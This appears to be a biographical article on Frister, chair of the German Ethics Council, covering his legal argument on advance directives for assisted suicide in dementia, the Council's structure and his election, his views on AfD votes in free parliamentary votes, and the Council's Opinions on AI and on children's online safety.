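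The Ethics Council's opinion *Suizid* (2022) covers responsibility, prevention and what makes a decision to die a free one. Frister was an ordinary member of the Council when it was published that September. He was also listed in the programme of the Council's 2024 briefing for members of parliament on how to judge in practice whether such a decision is free. The opinion is that of the Council as a whole, and Frister noted in his lecture that the Council had reached no common view on whether people can request assisted suicide in an advance directive.

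The question matters most to someone with an early diagnosis of dementia. Suppose a woman wants to live as long as she recognises her children and to die with assistance after that. By then she will no longer be able to decide freely, so the issue is whether she can make that decision now.

Frister began with the Civil Code's rule on advance directives. The rule covers medical measures, so it does not apply directly to assisted suicide, but its basic idea would fit. The obstacle is section 216 of the Criminal Code, which the 2020 ruling left in place. Because of that section, people who want to end their lives must carry out the act themselves. Frister argued that, after the ruling, this requirement can only serve to guard against haste, since people prove they mean it by carrying out the act.

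But swallowing a lethal drug proves the woman's wish to die only while she can still decide freely. Frister concluded that current law does not recognise her directive, and that anyone who helps her after she has lost that capacity commits a crime, even though she asked for the help while she was competent.

He was unhappy with this result because it pushes people like her to die earlier than they want, while they can still decide for themselves, so a rule meant to protect life would shorten it. He therefore proposed reading section 216 more narrowly for people whose illness will foreseeably take away their capacity to decide, and treating their directives as an exception. He argued that courts already accept other limits to the section, so one more would not make the law inconsistent. In 2022, for example, the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a woman who had injected her seriously ill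 husband with insulin at his request, because it considered him to have controlled his own death. Frister would give no effect to other people's directives for assisted suicide.

The best argument against the exception comes from Frister's own reasoning. If the final act confirms nothing once the patient has lost capacity, the decision rests entirely on the directive, and his slides propose no other way to prove that the wish is still serious. Somebody also has to choose the day, prepare the drug and hand it to a person who does not understand what it is. That is hard to distinguish from killing, and the insulin case helps little here because the husband knew what was happening. An opponent can accept that some patients die too early because of the present law and still hold that nobody should help someone who cannot understand the act to die. Frister thinks a decision made in advance can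 be enough, at least for patients who would otherwise die earlier because of the law.

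## Member and chair of the German Ethics Council

Frister supports letting some people with dementia arrange assisted suicide in advance, while the Council he chairs has no common view on this. Such differences between the chair and the Council are normal, because Parliament designed the Council for people who disagree and the chair has few ways to bring them to a shared position.

### How the Council works

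The Ethics Council Act of 2007, in the English translation by the German Ethics Council (2007), provides for 26 members from fields such as medicine, theology, philosophy, economics and law. The president of the Bundestag appoints them, half on the proposal of parliament and half on the proposal of the federal government. Members of federal or state parliaments or governments cannot serve on the council. Council members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. If someone resigns early, the successor gets a full four years, so members' terms come to end on different dates.

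The members choose their own subjects, but the Bundestag and the government can also ask them for an Opinion, which is a report with recommendations. Both receive each Opinion before the public does, and the Act does not oblige them to follow it.

A working group usually drafts the Opinion, and its spokesperson presents it to the full Council for discussion and adoption. Members who disagree can add a dissenting position to the Opinion, in which case the Council normally prints the names of those who support each position. For urgent matters, the Council can issue "Ad Hoc Recommendations" through a faster procedure. This procedure needs the approval of a majority of all members, while ordinary decisions need only a majority of those present.

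The members elect their chair by secret ballot for a four-year term. Under the 21 March 2025 version of the council's rules of procedure (German Ethics Council, 2025), a candidate needs a majority of all members in the first round. If no candidate gets one, there is a run-off. If the run-off is tied, the members vote again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair is chosen by lot.

The chair presides over the Council's meetings, usually held monthly in Berlin, represents the Council in public and supervises its office. The chair and deputies form the board, which prepares the agenda and can call urgent meetings. But the full Council decides the final agenda, and any seven members can force an extraordinary meeting within ten days. Under the rules, the chair has no veto or casting vote.

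A chair's influence therefore depends largely on what he says in public, which the rules barely regulate. Members who want to dissent from a majority decision in the media are expected to explain their dissent to the Council first, but the rules do not cover a chair who gives an interview on a subject the Council has not decided. Like every member, he represents his personal convictions, but he also speaks for the Council, and newspaper readers may not notice which role he is speaking in.

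### From new member to chair

Frister was one of the 24 members of the Council that met in its new composition on 28 May 2020. The Council had 24 members because the Bundestag had confirmed only 11 of its 13 candidates that April. The Council's introductions of its members in 2020 and 2024 do not include who proposed each member, so it is unclear whether parliament or the government proposed Frister.

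In the Deutscher Ethikrat's 2020 introduction, *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, Frister presented himself as a criminal lawyer who wanted to help balance ethics and law. He wrote that a liberal state must justify its criminal prohibitions ethically but also tolerate different ethical convictions. On this view, the state should not punish an act merely because it violates society's prevailing convictions, so a criminal ban on surrogacy, for example, needs a better reason than widespread disapproval.

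Michael Schmidt-Salomon of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a secular humanist foundation, complained that the appointments of 30 April 2020 had made the Council neither more plural nor more liberal nor more competent. He pointed out that nine members had supported stronger rights of self-determination at the end of life in a minority vote in 2017, and that six of them had now left. Frister has since taken a liberal position on assisted suicide, but his appointment alone did not make up for the six departures.

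Four-year Council terms that began on 30 April 2020 ended in spring 2024, but the Bundestag did not vote on its candidates for the next round until June. Bundestag president Bärbel Bas then appointed 21 people with effect from 10 October (German Ethics Council, 2024). Four other members were still serving earlier terms. If Frister's first term also began on 30 April 2020, he was formally off the Council for about five months, although his profile lists him as a member since 2020.

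The Bundestag rejected the candidate of the AfD (Alternative für Deutschland), a far-right party, on 6 June 2024, which left the Council with 25 members. On 11 June 2026 the party's parliamentary group again proposed a candidate, Silke Schröder, in the Bundestag's *Wahl eines vom Deutschen Bundestag zu benennenden Mitglieds des Deutschen Ethikrats* (2026).

The new Council elected Frister chair at its first meeting, which began on 14 November 2024. He succeeded Alena Buyx, a professor of medicine who had chaired the Council since 2020. The members also elected three deputies: the digital ethicist Judith Simon, the doctor and ethicist Eva Winkler, and the neuroscientist Susanne Schreiber, who had already been a deputy under Buyx. The Council announced the result on 15 November, without giving a vote count.

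Frister cannot remain chair beyond October 2028, although his four-year term in the office would otherwise run until November. The Act allows a chair to serve a second term, but only members can hold the office, and his second and last term as a member began on 10 October 2024.

In the later edition of *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, which introduces the members appointed in 2024, Frister describes his main task as conducting the ethical debate with the other members and bringing it to the public, which he considers especially important in difficult times. He also wants the Council to help make debate about fundamental ethical questions, both in general and in the life sciences, as rational as possible. He no longer mentions criminal law, the subject of his 2020 statement.

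### What the Council has done under Frister

In January 2025 the members debated several topics in public and voted to write their first Opinions of the term on long-term care and neurotechnology, according to Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2025*. They then held a public hearing on each topic and were still working on both Opinions in July 2026. The six experts at the long-term care hearing included two nurses' representatives, a regional manager from a care home provider and a care home resident.

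The Council's large conferences have dealt with broader themes. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief 01/25* (2025) covers one on solidarity in June 2025 and announces another, on knowledge and power, for that autumn. The 2026 annual conference, on protecting democracy, took place in Weimar on 17 June, the anniversary of the 1953 uprising in East Germany. Closing the conference, Frister argued that historical events are not inevitable and result to a considerable extent from human decisions. He concluded that people can also overcome the present crisis of democracy, and that everyone has to contribute.

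The Council also briefs members of parliament. On 17 March 2026, Frister was one of five Council members on the programme of *Zur Widerspruchslösung bei der Organspende* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026), an online session about opt-out organ donation.

His interviews that summer were more contentious. He commented on how parliament should deal with the AfD and later spoke about surrogacy and double standards in reproductive medicine.

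### Majorities with AfD votes

Germany's other parties refuse to cooperate with the AfD, a policy they call the firewall. This is particularly difficult on questions of medical ethics, because the Bundestag usually suspends party discipline for these and members from different parties draft motions together. Two such motions were under discussion in June 2026. One would have introduced the opt-out rule for organ donation. The other concerned a test for trisomies that analyses fetal DNA in the pregnant woman's blood. Public health insurers have paid for the test since 2022, and the motion's supporters wanted to monitor the consequences. Annuschka Zak reported in the newspaper *junge Welt* that the Bundestag was due to vote on this motion on 25 or 26 June.

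Frister told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the Bundestag should not avoid votes on medical ethics without party discipline because a majority might include AfD votes. Otherwise, he argued, parliament risks losing the chance to decide these questions in this way. osna.fm's *Ethics Chairman Challenges Political Firewall* reports that he generally supports keeping apart from the AfD (the "firewall") but thinks this makes sense only where parties vote as blocs. The headline of a German news report, *Ethikratsvorsitzender gegen Brandmauer bei medizinethischen Fragen* (2026), described him as "against the firewall" on medical ethics, which slightly overstates his position.

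The AfD holds 24% of the seats, so if everyone votes and the whole AfD group votes no, a motion needs the support of about two thirds of the other members. Sabine Dittmar, a Social Democrat who supports the opt-out rule, said that her group aims for around 70% among the democratic parties, which would be enough.

If some AfD members want to vote yes, sponsors who refuse to win with their help still need the same two thirds from other members. About a third of those members could then block a motion that most of parliament supports, and the AfD could damage a proposal by announcing its support. This is a good reason to accept Frister's view.

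The politicians who responded mostly addressed a slightly different question, whether to ask for AfD votes. Stephan Pilsinger of the Christian Social Union, who opposes the opt-out rule, said his group neither talks to the AfD nor does anything with it, but conceded that AfD votes could be decisive. Dittmar's group had invited AfD members to an information event but did not expect their support. Corinna Rüffer of the Greens, who wanted a review of the blood test, went furthest, saying that nobody aims for a majority with the AfD on such issues because its leading figures express hostility to disabled people.

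Rüffer's objection has some merit, since her motion was meant partly to protect disabled people. If sponsors expect AfD votes, they may write motions with those votes in mind, even without negotiating with the party. Frister's position does not require this but offers no safeguard against it.

His exception also assumes that AfD members vote by conscience. Martin Sichert, the AfD group's health spokesman, said that his party has no party discipline and that its members hold different views on the blood test, but that they all categorically reject the opt-out rule. Unanimity does not prove that anyone gave orders, but when a group votes as a bloc, it is hard to tell whether its members were told to.

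### The 2023 Opinion on AI

The German Ethics Council published *Humans and Machines* (2023) on 20 March 2023, when Buyx was chair and Frister an ordinary member. Simon was spokesperson for the working group, according to a biographical note in *Denken bleibt Pflicht* (Sommer, 2025). At the press conference, Buyx (2023) said that ChatGPT had made the public aware of AI a few months earlier, but machine learning had long been part of everyday life. Her examples included diagnosing cancer and practising English vocabulary with schoolchildren.

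The Opinion's central demand, according to the press release, is that AI must extend human flourishing and not diminish it (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023). The Council applies this test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. It starts from the view that AI systems do not act in the full sense and cannot bear responsibility, so a person has to answer for a decision even if software prepared it.

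The case of a radiologist who uses AI to look for tumours shows how the test works. If the software points out something she would have missed, it extends what she can do. If after some years she can no longer read a scan without it, or signs off its results because checking takes too long, it has diminished her abilities, even if the diagnoses are as good as before. The same program can do either, so the test is about how a hospital organises its work. It helps less in deciding how much loss of human skill is acceptable when the software makes fewer mistakes.

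The Council adopted the Opinion as a body, so the Opinion is not evidence of Frister's own views on AI, though its emphasis on responsibility may remind readers of his work on guilt.

### The 2026 Opinion on children online

The Council's next major text on digital technology appeared under Frister. In October 2025 Julia Klöckner, Bas's successor as president of the Bundestag, asked the Council to consider a social media ban for children. The Council responded on 11 June 2026 with *Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung von Kindern und Jugendlichen in der digitalen Welt*, which contains 13 recommendations. Simon was again the spokesperson.

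The German Ethics Council opposes a legal minimum age for social media, Frister said in its press release, *Kein pauschales Social-Media-Verbot für Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026). Presenting the Council's position at the press conference, he explained that warding off dangers is not enough and that children also need suitable ways to take part online, because many important parts of their lives now happen there.

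Australia has barred under-16s from having accounts on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok since the end of 2025, and Britain announced a similar rule in June 2026. The German Ethics Council's newsletter, *Infobrief 01/26* (2026), objects that such rules are often easy to get around. Some children pretend to be older, others use technical tricks to appear to be in another country, and many never face an age check at all. The checks can also collect identity documents, biometric details or patterns of behaviour, which may give large technology companies even more power to monitor their users.

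The Council wants to restrict particular content and functions according to their risk instead of imposing a ban. Features that encourage excessive use would be prohibited for everyone, including adults, and providers would have to make the spaces that minors can enter safer. Much of this would build on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which the Council wants the authorities to enforce much better, even if technology companies resist.

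The Council proposes controlling access at three levels. First, parents should get much better tools to limit apps, functions and total screen time on a child's device. Second, age checks on the device can supplement these tools. Third, where the law requires stricter proof of age, the Council recommends the EU's planned digital identity wallet, provided that users can prove the necessary fact, such as being over 16, without revealing anything else, and that nobody can link their separate uses of the wallet.

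The first level depends largely on parents, so children whose parents have little time or technical knowledge would get the least protection from it, and they may need it most. Supporters of a ban can also argue that a single family can hardly keep a child off a platform that the whole class uses, whereas a law would apply to the whole class. The prohibition on features that encourage excessive use partly addresses both points because it does not depend on parents, but it would need effective enforcement, which the Council finds lacking so far.

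The text's third recommendation is that the rules protecting minors in the media should take more account of the risks generative AI poses to children. Others include keeping private phones and tablets largely out of schools, involving children in designing the rules, and protecting the democratic process from manipulation.

### Frister on AI

Frister himself seems to have said very little about AI. In his editorial in the July 2026 newsletter, he mentions the dangers of generative AI only in a sentence listing what the Council's recommendations cover. None of the three areas he names as his focus on the Council involves AI. Among his selected publications, the 2010 criminal law essay on the control of machines comes closest to the subject.

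Other members of the Council have the relevant expertise. Aldo Faisal, who describes himself as its first computer scientist and engineer, leads its work on neurotechnology. When he opened the hearing in March 2026, he warned that neurotechnologies create new ways to influence people's thinking and will, and said that advances in AI are helping them move from medicine into the consumer market. One expert told the members that since about 2018, more companies have been developing such products for consumers than for medical use. Another, Ilina Singh of the University of Oxford, discussed AI companions, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or adviser.

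Simon, who had led the work on both digital Opinions, left the Council in June 2026 when her term ended. The environmental ethicist Uta Eser joined the board on 1 July. Simon's seat went to the government's nominee, Catrin Misselhorn, a philosophy professor in Göttingen who works on AI and the ethics of robots and machines. Her term began on 1 December. Frister welcomed her on behalf of the Council in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Catrin Misselhorn in den Deutschen Ethikrat berufen* (2026) and said it looked forward to working with her, but he did not comment on her field.
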